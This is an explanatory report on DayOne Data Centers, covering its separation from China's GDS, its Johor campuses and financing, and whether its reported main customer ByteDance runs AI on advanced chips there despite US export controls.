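# DayOne Data Centers: its Johor campuses and the dispute over offshore computing for Chinese AI companies

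## What is DayOne, and how Chinese is it?

DayOne Data Centers builds and runs very large data centers, mostly for internet and cloud-computing companies. Its headquarters are in Singapore, and its main base is in the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor. The business began in 2022 as the international arm of GDS Holdings, one of China's biggest data-center operators, and took its present name in January 2025. By September 2026 it had about 962 megawatts (MW) of capacity in service, according to *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Capacity, the usual measure of a data center's size, is the electrical power it can supply to customers' equipment. Reuters' *DayOne Data Centers files for US IPO* (2026) reported that the company applied on 5 October 2026 to sell shares in the United States. That plan is now on hold. Many of the figures below come from press accounts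 of the application, a Form F-1, which is the registration document that foreign companies file with the US securities regulator.

People concerned with AI policy discuss DayOne because of its customers. The United States requires a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips (processors for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series) to China, and Chinese technology companies have become heavy users of data centers in Southeast Asia. One customer brought in nearly 70% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. 智东西, citing the news site The Information, identifies that customer as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The worry is that offshore compute, meaning processing power that a company uses outside its own country, could give Chinese AI developers access to the chips that US export controls deny them in China.

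Part of that dispute is over whether DayOne, which has a Singapore address and a Chinese past, should be considered a Chinese company. The answer depends on whether the test is who can give DayOne orders, who can influence its decisions, or which customers it could not do without.

### Landlord, chip owner and user

DayOne is a wholesale operator. It secures land and electricity, then builds the data centers, including their power and cooling equipment, using prefabricated modules to save time. 智东西 puts delivery at 8.5 to 12 months and costs at 20% to 30% below the average of competitors such as AirTrunk, Equinix and Digital Realty, figures that probably come from DayOne. Customers rent capacity by the megawatt, usually for 10 to 15 years, on take-or-pay contracts, which means they pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. They install and run their own servers, while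 DayOne looks after the building and guarantees an agreed level of service. Customers also generally pay for the electricity they use, and DayOne covers the cost of land, construction, power equipment and cooling.

DayOne has few customers, and they place very large orders. Seven companies account for most of the 2.3 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) that customers have booked, according to the summary of the F-1 in 金融界's *字节御用数据中心，要IPO了* (2026). Capacity in service and under construction also totals almost exactly 2.3 GW, so DayOne seems to build largely to fill signed orders.

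The wholesale model also splits what a layperson might call "running an AI data center" into three roles. These are the landlord, which owns or controls the building, the owner of the chips, and the user of the compute. The user may be in another country and reach the chips over a network, which export-control lawyers call remote access. A big internet company that installs its own servers is both chip owner and user, but the two are often different companies.

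In late 2026, DayOne's dealings with Speedmatrix showed the division between the landlord and the tenant, which would normally hold the chips. Speedmatrix is a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean "neocloud", or company that fills data-center space with AI chips and sells access to them. It had rented 18 MW from DayOne, according to unnamed people cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Megaspeed's business included giving Chinese customers remote access to advanced Nvidia chips. In November the US government put Megaspeed and its units on the Entity List, which bars listed companies from buying AI chips and other advanced technology without a US licence. DayOne then told its lenders that it was ending the contracts. The article describes Megaspeed's customers only in general terms, so it does not establish that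 Chinese users were working on machines in DayOne's building.

The same arrangement can exist without a Chinese company. 金融界 describes a planned campus on the Indonesian island of Batam where DayOne is to provide the building and Firmus, an Australian company backed by Nvidia, intends to install at least 170,000 advanced chips, reportedly with Meta as the main tenant.

DayOne's nationality therefore reveals very little about who uses its data centers. A company with no Chinese shareholders could rent every hall to ByteDance. Ownership does affect who chooses the tenants, who profits, and how far regulators, banks and investors trust what the company says about itself.

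### How GDS's share shrank

GDS began to expand abroad in 2021, when it acquired sites in Nusajaya Tech Park in Johor and Nongsa Digital Park on Batam. In May 2022 it set up a holding company for everything it owned outside mainland China. The company's legal name was DigitalLand Holdings, but it traded as GDS International. It was registered in the Cayman Islands and had its headquarters in Singapore.

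GDS still owned all of DayOne in March 2024, when the first outside investors agreed to put in US$587 million in a Series A round. The Chinese private-equity firm Boyu Capital was among them, according to Wilson Sonsini (2024), the law firm that advised it. The company issued new shares to the investors, which reduced GDS's stake to 52.7%, still a majority.

GDS lost its majority stake in the unit through the Series B funding round. In October 2024 GDS (2024) announced that investors, most of them new and American, would buy US$1.0 billion of shares in the unit. The US investment firm Coatue Management led the round, and the Baupost Group took a substantial part. GDS had the right to buy enough of the new shares to keep its percentage but chose not to. In December the round grew to US$1.2 billion when the SoftBank Vision Fund and Kenneth Griffin, the chief executive of Citadel, joined, according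 to GDS International (2024). The Standard's *Data centre operator DayOne aims to raise over US$1 billion, sources say* reported that this left GDS with 35.6%.

With Series B, GDS stopped consolidating the unit, meaning that it no longer counted the unit's revenue and debts as its own, and it lost the right to appoint a majority of the unit's directors. This matters more for the question of control than the date the company celebrates, 1 January 2025, when GDS International became DayOne. DayOne (2024) declared itself autonomous in governance, operations, finance and technology, but GDS had already given up control of the board as a condition of the American investment.

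A third funding round, Series C, reduced GDS's stake in DayOne to less than a fifth. In January 2026 DayOne announced that it had raised over US$2 billion at twice the share price of the previous round. The total had reached US$4.5 billion by the final close in June. *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS' Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO* (Cole, 2026) names Coatue and Hillhouse Investment as the leaders of that close and as DayOne's two largest shareholders. The new investors included the Indonesia Investment Authority, the sovereign wealth fund of Indonesia, where DayOne is building. GDS sold US$385 million of its shares back to DayOne at the Series C price. According to both press accounts of the F-1, GDS now holds 19.4%, while Coatue and entities connected with Hillhouse hold about 19.5% each.

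GDS's stake in DayOne fell from 35.6% to 19.4% mostly because other investors bought new shares, and the published figures support this. The stake was worth about US$1.3 billion at the Series B price and about US$2.6 billion once the price doubled, which values all of DayOne at about US$7.3 billion before the new money. Adding the US$4.5 billion from investors and subtracting the US$385 million paid to GDS in a share buyback gives about US$11.4 billion. GDS's remaining US$2.2 billion is 19.4% of that, which matches the reported holding. Without the buyback, GDS would have ended at about 22%.

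GDS still has a large financial interest in how DayOne performs. It said that the buyback returned about 95% of the money it had originally invested, and it valued its remaining stake at over US$2.2 billion, so it could still make a large profit with little of its original capital at risk.

### Who runs the company

Jamie Khoo is the chief executive and already held the post at the launch in January 2025. It is less clear who chairs the company. William Huang, the founder, chairman and chief executive of GDS, chaired GDS International before the separation. In its launch announcement, DayOne called him chairman and introduced Lim Ah Doo, the chairman of the Singapore agribusiness company Olam Group, as a new co-chairman. A year later, Mingtiandi's *Indonesia Sovereign Fund Lifts DayOne Data Centres Capital Raise* still described Huang as chair. In its releases of June 2026, DayOne calls both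 men chairman. Most likely they have shared the post since the end of 2024 and the company uses the prefix "co-" inconsistently.

The rest of the board looks international, surely by design. At the launch, DayOne said "independent investor directors" made up more than half of the board. The vice-chairman was Gary Wojtaszek, a former head of the US data-center company CyrusOne, and the board's advisers included Bob McCooey, a vice chairman of the Nasdaq exchange, and Ken Miyauchi, a former head of SoftBank Corp. In May 2026 DayOne added Nicolas Aguzin, who ran the Hong Kong stock exchange from 2021 to 2024 (DayOne, 2026).

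The three people DayOne presented at its launch as chairman, co-chairman and vice-chairman were all on the board of GDS, its former parent, thirteen months later. GDS's *Notice of General Meeting of Holders of the Series B Preferred Shares*, from February 2026, lists Huang, Lim and Wojtaszek as directors. Lim is listed as an independent director, and neither he nor Wojtaszek made his career at GDS. Although DayOne does have its own board, the overlap makes DayOne look less independent of GDS than it suggested in Reuters' *Data centre operator DayOne aims to raise over $1 billion, sources say* (2025), where it said it has its own management team, board and investors.

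### Control, influence and dependence

The public evidence on legal control favours DayOne's account. GDS holds less than a fifth of the shares, two other investors each hold slightly more, and GDS has told its shareholders that it can no longer appoint most of the directors.

There are two reasons for caution. The first is that a shareholder's voting power can differ from its stake. Huang owns only 2.8% of GDS, yet he can appoint six of its eleven directors because the company's articles give his class of shares special rights. The press accounts of DayOne's F-1 report who holds how many shares but not whether anyone holds special voting rights, so the evidence that DayOne has no controlling shareholder is strong but incomplete.

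The other is Hillhouse, which Zhang Lei founded in Beijing in 2005. Hillhouse and GDS, both investors with Chinese origins, together hold 39% of DayOne. That total is weak evidence of how Chinese the company is, because nothing public indicates that the two vote together, and where an investment firm was founded does not show whose money it invests.

DayOne's Singapore headquarters are weaker evidence that the company is not Chinese than they first appear. Its holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but so is GDS, so registration does not distinguish the two. Malaysia, which generated 87% of revenue in the first half of 2026, matters far more to the business than Singapore does. The best argument for calling DayOne Singaporean is that two Singapore state agencies, one of them the Economic Development Board (EDB), awarded it scarce data-center capacity in a selective scheme, according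 to EDB's *DayOne Breaks Ground on First Singapore Data Center*. But 智东西 dates the award to 2023, when GDS still owned the whole business. Singapore was evidently willing to approve a Chinese-owned operator, so the award is no evidence that DayOne later stopped being one.

DayOne's Chinese connection is clearest in Huang's influence. He founded GDS and chairs both companies, so he can influence DayOne without holding a majority of its shares. He also has commercial reasons to present GDS as Chinese-controlled and DayOne as separate from China. In the February 2026 notice, GDS told shareholders that some customers in mainland China would in future give certain work only to data-center companies controlled by Chinese nationals. The board therefore proposed to raise Huang's special shares from 20 votes each to 50, which would lift his voting power in the election of most directors from about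 36% to about 59%. DayOne's prospects, by contrast, depend on appearing independent of China. Unnamed analysts cited by Mingtiandi saw its new name as a way to distance the overseas business from its Shanghai-based parent at a time of geopolitical risk, and perhaps to prepare a share sale. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* calls this kind of move the "Singapore flip" in its headline. The separation is real, as the American investors' money and the loss of board rights show, but given these incentives, the companies' share registers deserve more weight than their descriptions of themselves.

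DayOne's customers also came from GDS. ByteDance first appeared among GDS's customers in 2020, two years before the overseas company existed, and GDS still helped look after DayOne's customers for some time after the separation. DayOne eventually paid to end that arrangement. According to 智东西, DayOne named the settlement, along with share-based pay, as a main cause of its losses, which reached about US$367 million in 2025. It seems fair to read the payment both as evidence that DayOne was serious about cutting ties and as evidence of how much was left to cut after it had declared itself autonomous.

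No settlement could end DayOne's dependence on its largest customer. 金融界 reports that this customer accounted for about 69% of DayOne's revenue in 2025, while GDS's largest customer accounted for about 30% of its revenue from 2023 to 2025. If DayOne's customer is ByteDance, as reported, DayOne, which left China, relies far more on a single Chinese client than GDS, which stayed, relies on any of its own. ByteDance's leverage comes from its next order, which DayOne hopes to win when it chooses where to build. ByteDance gets no votes as a customer, and it cannot easily threaten to leave because a take-or-pay contract obliges it to keep paying for space it has reserved.

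## What has DayOne built in Johor and elsewhere, and who is paying for it?

DayOne has built mostly in Johor because it is next to Singapore, which allows very few new data centers. Singapore relies on imported water and electricity, and in 2019 it imposed a moratorium on new data centers because they consumed so much, according to Fortune (2025). The government has since allowed small amounts of new capacity, and DayOne's award was enough for a single 20 MW building. In Johor, the company has built more than twenty times as much capacity, on cheaper land and with direct network links to Singapore.

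DayOne markets Singapore, Johor and Batam as one region. Singapore supplies the network connections, Johor the cheap land and electricity, and Batam the room to expand. DayOne said in its F-1 that it has about 33% of the region's data-center market, measured by the capacity customers have booked, 智东西 reports. More than half of DayOne's booked capacity is still unfinished.

### The Johor campuses

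Nusajaya Tech Park is the older and larger campus. According to DatacenterDynamics, GDS bought the land in July 2021, broke ground in April 2022 and then opened three buildings totalling 69.5 MW. *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tracks the much bigger second phase using satellite images, company statements and a model that estimates a building's power from its cooling equipment. It puts the second phase at 50 MW at the end of 2024, 240 MW in January 2026 and 473 MW across ten buildings in October 2026. The two phases together come to about 540 MW.

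The October figure is a projection. In April the last four buildings looked mostly complete, and Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity. The projection is plausible because the company's totals show that its capacity in service rose by 287 MW between June and September, and the four buildings would account for 233 MW of that.

DayOne began developing its second campus, at Kempas Tech Park, in 2024, according to its company timeline. DayOne had 390 MW in service in Johor on 30 January 2026. Adding the first phase to Epoch AI's estimate puts about 310 MW of that at Nusajaya, which leaves about 80 MW for Kempas. The Kempas campus has probably grown since then. DayOne's web page *Johor, Malaysia Data Center* gives both 390 MW "in service" and "over 478 MW" of operational capacity, most likely because someone updated only one of the numbers.

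Both campuses have outgrown their plans. In July 2025, the general manager of DayOne's Malaysian company told The Star that the two together would reach up to 500 MW (*Malaysia to be focus of DayOne's plans*, 2025). If Epoch AI is right, Nusajaya alone has now passed that total.

DayOne does not appear to have a campus at Sedenak Tech Park, another data-center cluster in Johor. Its website and announcements name only Nusajaya and Kempas, and The Star's *DayOne’s next move in focus* (2026) also counted two Johor sites in late August. The large projects at Sedenak belong to other companies. Vantage Data Centers (2025), an American operator, announced that it was buying a campus of more than 300 MW there from Yondr Group. The Malaysian utility group YTL Power plans one of 1.3 to 1.5 GW, according to Southeast Asia Infrastructure.

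An old plan for Kulai could have given DayOne a third campus in Johor. In April 2022 GDS and YTL Power (2022) agreed to develop 168 MW in eight buildings at YTL's data-center park there, with the first phase due in 2024. DatacenterDynamics later described it as GDS's second Johor site. DayOne's current list of campuses does not include it, so the plan has probably lapsed or passed to someone else.

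### Booked, built and billed

DayOne counts capacity at several stages, so its company-wide totals are easy to misread. The table below compares them. The billed figures up to June 2026 come from *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (2026), an account of the F-1 by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Most of the figures for capacity in service and under construction come from *DayOne в ходе подготовки к IPO объявила о планаха более чем вдвое* (2026), a summary of Datacenter Dynamics' reporting by the Russian trade site ServerNews. The June bookings come from Converge Digest, and the October totals come from DayOne's own announcement (2026).

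| Date | Billed | In service | Under construction | Booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 213 MW | – | – | – |
| June 2026 | 666 MW | 675 MW | 1.1 GW | over 1.5 GW |
| September 2026 | – | 962 MW | 1,328 MW | 2.3 GW |
| 14 October 2026 | over 1 GW | – | – | 2.3 GW |

A booked megawatt is one that a customer has contracted for. It counts as in service once DayOne has built it and made it ready, and as billed once the customer is paying. On any date, bookings should therefore be the highest of the three figures and billings the lowest. In June 2026, customers were paying for 666 of the 675 MW in service, so DayOne had almost no finished space standing idle.

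In October DayOne was billing for more capacity than it had in service a few weeks earlier, probably because it was expanding so quickly. Between the end of June and 20 September the company added about 3.5 MW a day, and another three and a half weeks at that rate would have brought its capacity in service to roughly 1,045 MW.

Bookings also seem to have jumped over the summer, though the June figure of "over 1.5 GW" is a minimum from a press release and may already have been out of date. If that figure was accurate, DayOne was building somewhat ahead of its orders in June, with nearly 1.8 GW finished or under construction. By September orders had caught up. DayOne plans to finish everything now under construction by December 2028. 智东西 also gives a total of 4.6 GW of "resources", but half of that is neither in service nor under construction, and is better understood as an option to build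 than as a measure of the business today.

### Power and water

The electricity comes from Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the main utility in peninsular Malaysia. DayOne claimed in June 2026 to be TNB's largest customer. The two companies have signed renewable-energy contracts under a government scheme that lets businesses buy green electricity directly from its producers. The first, in June 2025, covers up to 500 MW over 21 years, according to DayOne (2025). The contracts signed in June 2026 add solar farms with a peak output of about 1.5 GW and batteries that can store 2.2 GWh.

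DayOne describes the result as over 1 GW of renewable energy, but this won't be enough to run all its Malaysian data centers. They run day and night, while a solar farm in Malaysia averages less than a fifth of its peak output, so the new farms would supply under 300 MW on average. The batteries could carry a 500 MW load for about four and a half hours, so the campuses will still depend for much of the night on the ordinary grid, which runs mostly on coal and gas. The contracts also give DayOne renewable-energy certificates, which count towards its target of 100% renewable energy by 2030 whatever power the buildings are using at a given hour.

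Malaysia has become more selective about new data center projects. Blackridge Research's *Empyrion Wins Approval for Hyperscale Data Center in Johor* mentions a recent tightening of approvals and describes one 200 MW project as among the few in the country to have secured both a site and a power allocation. Blackridge is a market-research firm and gives little detail, but the terms of DayOne's latest Johor purchase are consistent with its account. DayOne has agreed to pay US$96.6 million for about 26 hectares at Tanjung Kupang, according to w.media's *DayOne deepens Johor data center push with US$ 96.6 million land deal*. The land is currently zoned for agriculture, and DayOne will pay in eight instalments as the project passes certain milestones, including approval from the government's Data Centre Task Force. DayOne evidently does not assume that it will get permission, even though it is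 the utility's largest customer.

Singapore and Johor also share water. Singapore's imported water comes from Johor, so a data center that moves across the strait because Singapore is short of water may draw on the same rivers.

### Outside Johor

Outside Johor, DayOne has large plans but few finished buildings. The largest planned project is a campus at Chonburi, Thailand, where it broke ground in 2025, with a planned power supply of 1 GW. 华尔街见闻 attributes the company's growth in early 2026 partly to Thai deliveries, but ServerNews says construction there began only recently, so the finished part is probably small.

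On Batam, DayOne had delivered 34 MW by 2025. The planned campus with Firmus would add 360 MW, but Firmus has had trouble raising money itself and shelved its share offering in October 2026. In Finland, a €1.2 billion, 120 MW campus at Lahti should open in early 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center startup DayOne closes $2B+ funding round* (2026). Baxtel, a data-center directory, lists a target of 560 MW for another site outside Helsinki. A 300 MW project in Spain is at an early stage. DayOne also operates in Hong Kong and Tokyo, and the first phase of its 20 MW Singapore building was due to open in 2026.

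The company is now looking to expand in Malaysia beyond Johor. The Star reported that DayOne has a conditional deal to buy 32 hectares outside Kuala Lumpur for RM618 million (about US$150 million).

### What DayOne pays for, and with whose money

The tenants, or whoever supplies their chips, pay for most of what goes into these campuses. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Nusajaya's second phase at US$17.9 billion, or about US$38 million per megawatt. DayOne's total assets were US$12.8 billion in June 2026. Its Lahti campus costs €10 million (about US$11 million) per megawatt, and construction in Johor is probably cheaper. Most of the difference must be the cost of chips and servers, which DayOne does not buy.

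DayOne's own share of the cost is still far more than it earns. Its revenue rose from US$178 million in 2024 to US$484 million in 2025, and reached US$512 million in the first half of 2026 alone. In that half-year the company spent US$3.11 billion on land, construction and equipment, about six times its revenue. Its operations brought in US$14 million of cash after running costs, less than half a percent of that spending.

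DayOne's losses matter less than they seem to. It lost US$77.2 million in the first half of 2026, up from US$12.6 million a year earlier, according to 智通财经's *新加坡数据中心运营商DayOne(DODC.US)申请在美上市 估值或冲刺200亿美元* (2026). The much larger loss of 2025 included US$342 million of share-based pay, which dilutes existing shareholders but uses no cash. The cash goes into construction. An operator that stopped expanding could in time support itself on its long contracts, but DayOne is still expanding.

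Outside investors and lenders cover the gap in roughly equal parts. At the end of June, DayOne had US$6.5 billion of liabilities, including US$4.4 billion of interest-bearing debt. It also had US$6.4 billion in convertible preferred shares, which it sold in the three funding rounds. Together, the liabilities and preferred shares slightly exceeded its total assets, so on paper nothing was left for the ordinary shareholders. This does not mean that their shares are worthless, because the balance sheet leaves out most of the value of the signed contracts.

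The largest loans are for Johor. In June 2025 DayOne arranged RM15 billion (about US$3.6 billion) of bank financing for its Malaysian data centers. Cheng (2026) reported in *DayOne secures $3.67bn financing to support Malaysia's AI buildout* that seven banks agreed in October 2026 to provide another RM15 billion. The banks appear to be CIMB, Crédit Agricole, DBS, Maybank, OCBC, Standard Chartered and UOB, since the article's tags include all seven. The lenders' joint statement put the total at RM30 billion, according to Hsiao (2026) in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*. In April, DayOne (2026) had promised that its cumulative investment in Malaysia would pass RM28 billion by the end of the year.

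These sums are the most DayOne may borrow, and it may not have drawn all of them. Banks are probably willing to lend so much because tenants have signed long take-or-pay contracts. The banks are therefore relying indirectly on a few tenants, especially the largest.

DayOne uses smaller loans to fund its projects in other markets. According to the company, it arranged up to €1 billion of mezzanine financing in December 2025, partly for Finland and apparently from the asset manager Brookfield. Mezzanine lenders get their money back after the banks and charge more for the risk. In November 2026, DayOne borrowed HK$1.86 billion (about US$237 million) to refinance and expand its Hong Kong project.

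### The share offering

DayOne planned to raise its next large sum by selling shares to the public. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *GDS-Backed DayOne Is Said to Eye $20 Billion Valuation in US IPO* (2026) cited unnamed people who said the company was aiming for a valuation of up to US$20 billion. By February it had chosen banks for an offering of about US$5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Asian Firm DayOne Said to Pick Banks for $5 Billion US IPO* (2026). The Star dates a first filing, presumably a confidential draft, to 11 August. DayOne (2026) announced that it had filed publicly on 5 October to list on Nasdaq under the symbol DODC. The company said it would spend the proceeds on new data centers and general business needs but did not give the size of the offering.

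The reported valuation of US$20 billion was ambitious, as it would have been three quarters higher than the value of about US$11.4 billion implied by DayOne's last private round only months earlier. If that figure included the US$5 billion of new money, the increase would have been closer to a third.

DayOne filed at a bad time for new share offerings. Reuters reported that day that rising bond yields and high interest rates were making the market uncertain. Four days later Firmus shelved its offering, also about US$5 billion, after investors objected to its short operating record, its debts and the scale of its building plans. DayOne's competitor AirTrunk then postponed a listing in Singapore. On 21 October 华尔街见闻 reported that DayOne was considering reducing its offering to between US$2.5 billion and US$3 billion, or delaying it.

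DayOne has put its planned US IPO on hold, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *Singapore-based DayOne said to pause US IPO plans on concerns* (2026), published on 20 November. They said that the company had made no final decision and might try again in 2027 if conditions improve. DayOne declined to comment. The article attributes the pause to investors' doubts about the high valuations of AI data-center companies, in a month when the Nasdaq 100 index had fallen by more than 6%. Anthropic's shares still rose 17% on their first day of trading that same week, so investors seem to have come to distrust expensive companies that borrow heavily to build, rather than AI companies in general.

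The article does not mention US chip rules as a reason for the pause. DayOne was already reconsidering in October, before the new US rule of November, so the rule cannot have prompted the rethink. The rule might make a later offering harder, but that is speculation.

The pause does not stop construction, but it makes DayOne more dependent on its banks. At its early 2026 pace, the company would spend the equivalent of the October loan in about seven months. At Lahti's cost per megawatt, finishing the remaining 1,328 MW would take roughly €13 billion. Even if cheaper sites and work already paid for halved that, DayOne would still need about twice the October loan. It can borrow more, sell more shares privately, or build more slowly.

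A long delay would also matter because, if DayOne has not gone public by the end of 2030, an agreed majority of the preferred shareholders can require it to begin a formal process to let them cash out, according to 华尔街见闻. An offering in 2027 would come three years before that deadline. The investors cannot demand their US$6.4 billion back, but DayOne would probably have to look for a buyer for the company or for their shares, on their schedule. The preferred shares also carry special rights on exit, and priority over ordinary shares if the company is sold or wound up.

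## Who uses DayOne's data centers, and do they run AI for Chinese companies?

DayOne has disclosed how much its biggest customers pay, but very little about how they use the space. Its F-1 does not name the largest customer but describes it as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. That customer supplied 69.4% of revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. The second-largest supplied 12.3% in 2025 and 15.1% in the first half of 2026, according to 金融界. The dollar amounts below are those percentages of DayOne's total revenue.

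| Customer | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest (reportedly ByteDance) | 69.4%, about US$336 million | 69.2%, about US$354 million |
| Second (reportedly Oracle) | 12.3%, about US$60 million | 15.1%, about US$77 million |
| All others | 18.3%, about US$89 million | 15.7%, about US$80 million |

The largest customer must also account for most of the revenue from the Johor campuses. DayOne earned 87% of its revenue in Malaysia in the first half of 2026, and all of its finished Malaysian buildings are in Johor. Even if all revenue from outside Malaysia came from the largest customer, that customer's Malaysian payments would still make up about 56% of DayOne's total revenue, or 65% of its Malaysian revenue. The customer's actual share of Malaysian revenue could be as high as 80%.

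### ByteDance and Oracle

DayOne's largest customer is very probably ByteDance, as The Information's unnamed sources say. Few companies fit DayOne's description of the customer, and separate evidence from Finland supports the identification. TikTok has announced two data centers there, in Kouvola and Lahti, at a combined cost of €2 billion. DayOne said in its F-1 that it has developed 281 MW in the same two towns since 2025 and that its largest customer has booked all of it, 金融界 reports.

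The Information reported, according to 智东西, that by September 2026 ByteDance had committed to rent 838 MW from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. The stated purpose was to provide video services and process e-commerce transactions. The total and the purpose seem to come from that one report. If ByteDance has booked all the Finnish capacity, about 557 MW of its commitment is in Malaysia and Thailand.

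ByteDance supplies nearly 70% of DayOne's revenue but has booked only about 36% of the capacity that customers have ordered (838 MW of 2.3 GW). This is probably because ByteDance ordered early and already pays for much of its space, while DayOne is still building most of what the others ordered. If every megawatt earned the same, ByteDance would have been paying for roughly 460 of the 666 MW that DayOne was billing in June. It would then have about 380 MW still to come, compared with more than 1,200 MW for all other customers.

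DayOne's dependence on ByteDance should therefore fall as new buildings open. The Information reported that ByteDance's share of contracts for 2027 is below 50%, which is plausible given that its share is moving from 69% towards 36%. ByteDance's payments would still nearly double if it took everything it has booked, so only its share would fall. New ByteDance orders would slow that fall.

A smaller share for ByteDance would not necessarily mean less Chinese use. Oracle, which press reports identify as the second customer, sells cloud computing to other companies, so a lease in its name does not show who uses the machines. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives Oracle as an example of a cloud company that rents compute to AI developers, and adds that the arrangements at individual data centers are often secret. Oracle's halls at DayOne could serve American AI companies, Chinese ones, or businesses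 running ordinary software such as payroll.

### What is known about the chips

The stated use of ByteDance's space sounds ordinary and makes commercial sense. Spending in Southeast Asia on TikTok Shop, the app's shopping service, more than quadrupled to US$4.4 billion in 2022, as DayOne was starting to build. In Finland, TikTok's data centers are part of Project Clover, its program for complying with European data rules.

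But "video services" can involve AI. TikTok uses machine-learning models to choose which videos each person sees, and it can run them on the same kinds of chips that developers use for chatbots. It would be surprising if ByteDance ran no AI in several hundred megawatts of new data centers. The important questions for the dispute over export controls are whether ByteDance has large numbers of advanced chips there, and whether it uses them to develop the kind of AI that the United States is trying to slow down in China.

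DayOne's filing is the most authoritative evidence about its business, but press accounts of the filing include no list of the chips in its data centers. The company describes its campuses as high-density and "AI-ready", meaning their power supply and cooling can support racks full of AI servers. The clearest public commitment to put AI chips in a DayOne building is Firmus's plan for Batam, but that campus is unfinished and its reported main tenant, Meta, is American.

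Reports on particular sites give more direct evidence about Chinese users but don't identify their machines. The best example is DayOne's lease to Speedmatrix, a unit of Megaspeed, but no public account establishes which chips Speedmatrix had there or who used them. Epoch AI cites a report that the second phase at Nusajaya was the first site in the region to support large-scale AI computing. This is good evidence that the buildings can support such computing, but weaker evidence of what tenants have installed there.

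Reporting on Johor makes it more plausible that Chinese companies run AI at DayOne's data centers, but does not tie that use to DayOne. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* reports that large American and Chinese technology companies treat the state as a prime hub for AI data centers. KrASIA's version of the article names ByteDance and Tencent among the Chinese companies in Johor's tech parks. Nikkei Asia also places ByteDance at Sedenak Tech Park, where DayOne does not appear to have a campus. ByteDance therefore has other places in Johor to put AI chips, so evidence that it uses them in the state does not show that it uses them at DayOne.

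Epoch AI lists Nusajaya as an operational AI data center and estimates its computing power as equal to about 584,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked it the fifth-largest known AI data center in the world by power. An update a few days later moved it out of the top five and also listed Kempas as an AI data center. These figures are inferred, so the ranking alone does not establish that DayOne's main tenant has one of the world's largest AI clusters.

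The estimate cannot support that conclusion, because Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the site's estimated power instead of counting them. It infers the type of chip, usually from what the owner is likely to have bought at the time, and divides the power by the amount each chip needs. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth four times out of five. Converting power to chips is much less reliable at Nusajaya, where Epoch AI lists the chip owner as unknown.

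That step also seems to assume that AI servers fill the halls. Epoch AI puts the capacity of the second phase's first two buildings at the equivalent of 34,000 H100s on 50 MW, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Its data for Colossus 1, Elon Musk's AI data center in Memphis, which Globaia (2026) republished, show 100,000 H100s on 139 MW, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The ratios are so close that Nusajaya would have almost no room for ordinary servers.

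Epoch AI takes a different approach when it knows more about how a company uses a site. At an Amazon campus in Ohio, it attributes only about 44% of the power to AI chips, because Amazon lists the types of servers it rents out there. The same share at Nusajaya would cut the estimate from 584,000 H100-equivalents to about 257,000. There is no particular reason to assume 44% is right for DayOne, but the estimate depends heavily on the share of power used by AI chips, which outsiders don't know.

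Epoch AI estimated the high cost of Nusajaya's second phase by applying the same cost per megawatt it uses for every site, assuming that about two-thirds of it goes to servers and networking. Because the estimate already assumes expensive AI hardware, it cannot confirm that AI chips are there.

No public source appears to identify a specific AI cluster that a Chinese company uses in a DayOne building. The available evidence suggests that ByteDance probably runs some AI in DayOne's buildings, which could support a great deal of it. The amount, the chips used and the purpose are unknown.

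### The Aolani cluster

The best-documented case of a Chinese company getting advanced AI chips in Malaysia involves ByteDance, a DayOne customer, but no one has shown that the chips are in DayOne's data centers. On 12 March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 B200 chips, according to The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026). These figures are consistent if each system is an NVL72, a cabinet-sized Nvidia server with 72 B200s.

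Aolani would buy the systems from Aivres, which assembles servers using Nvidia chips, and ByteDance would use them. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) gives the purpose as AI research and development. That work is much closer to the main American concern than serving videos or processing orders.

The planned cluster was also a very large step for Aolani, which told the newspaper that it was then operating about US$100 million of hardware, one twenty-fifth of the cluster's value. Aolani had leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The accounts from March describe a plan and do not establish that Aolani ever switched on all 36,000 chips.

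Nvidia and Aolani defended the arrangement, under which Aolani owns the chips and ByteDance uses them. An Nvidia spokesman said that the export rules are designed to let cloud companies build and operate outside restricted countries. Aolani said that it follows the rules and that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim to them. No published account appears to identify the building that houses the cluster or the landlord, and none is known to connect the cluster with DayOne.

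The cluster is still a useful measure of scale. According to data republished by Globaia, CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company, rents a 42 MW building in Norway with 20,096 B200s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI seems to have calculated the number of chips from the building's power, so this ratio is an engineering estimate. It implies about 150 kilowatts for each 72-chip system, including a share of the networking and other equipment around it.

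At that rate, 500 systems would need about 75 MW. DayOne also measures its bookings by the power available to customers' equipment, so the figures are comparable:

- ByteDance's 838 MW could power about eleven clusters of this size.
- The roughly 557 MW that it has probably booked in Malaysia and Thailand could power seven.
- Speedmatrix's 18 MW could power about 8,600 B200s, or nearly a quarter of one cluster.

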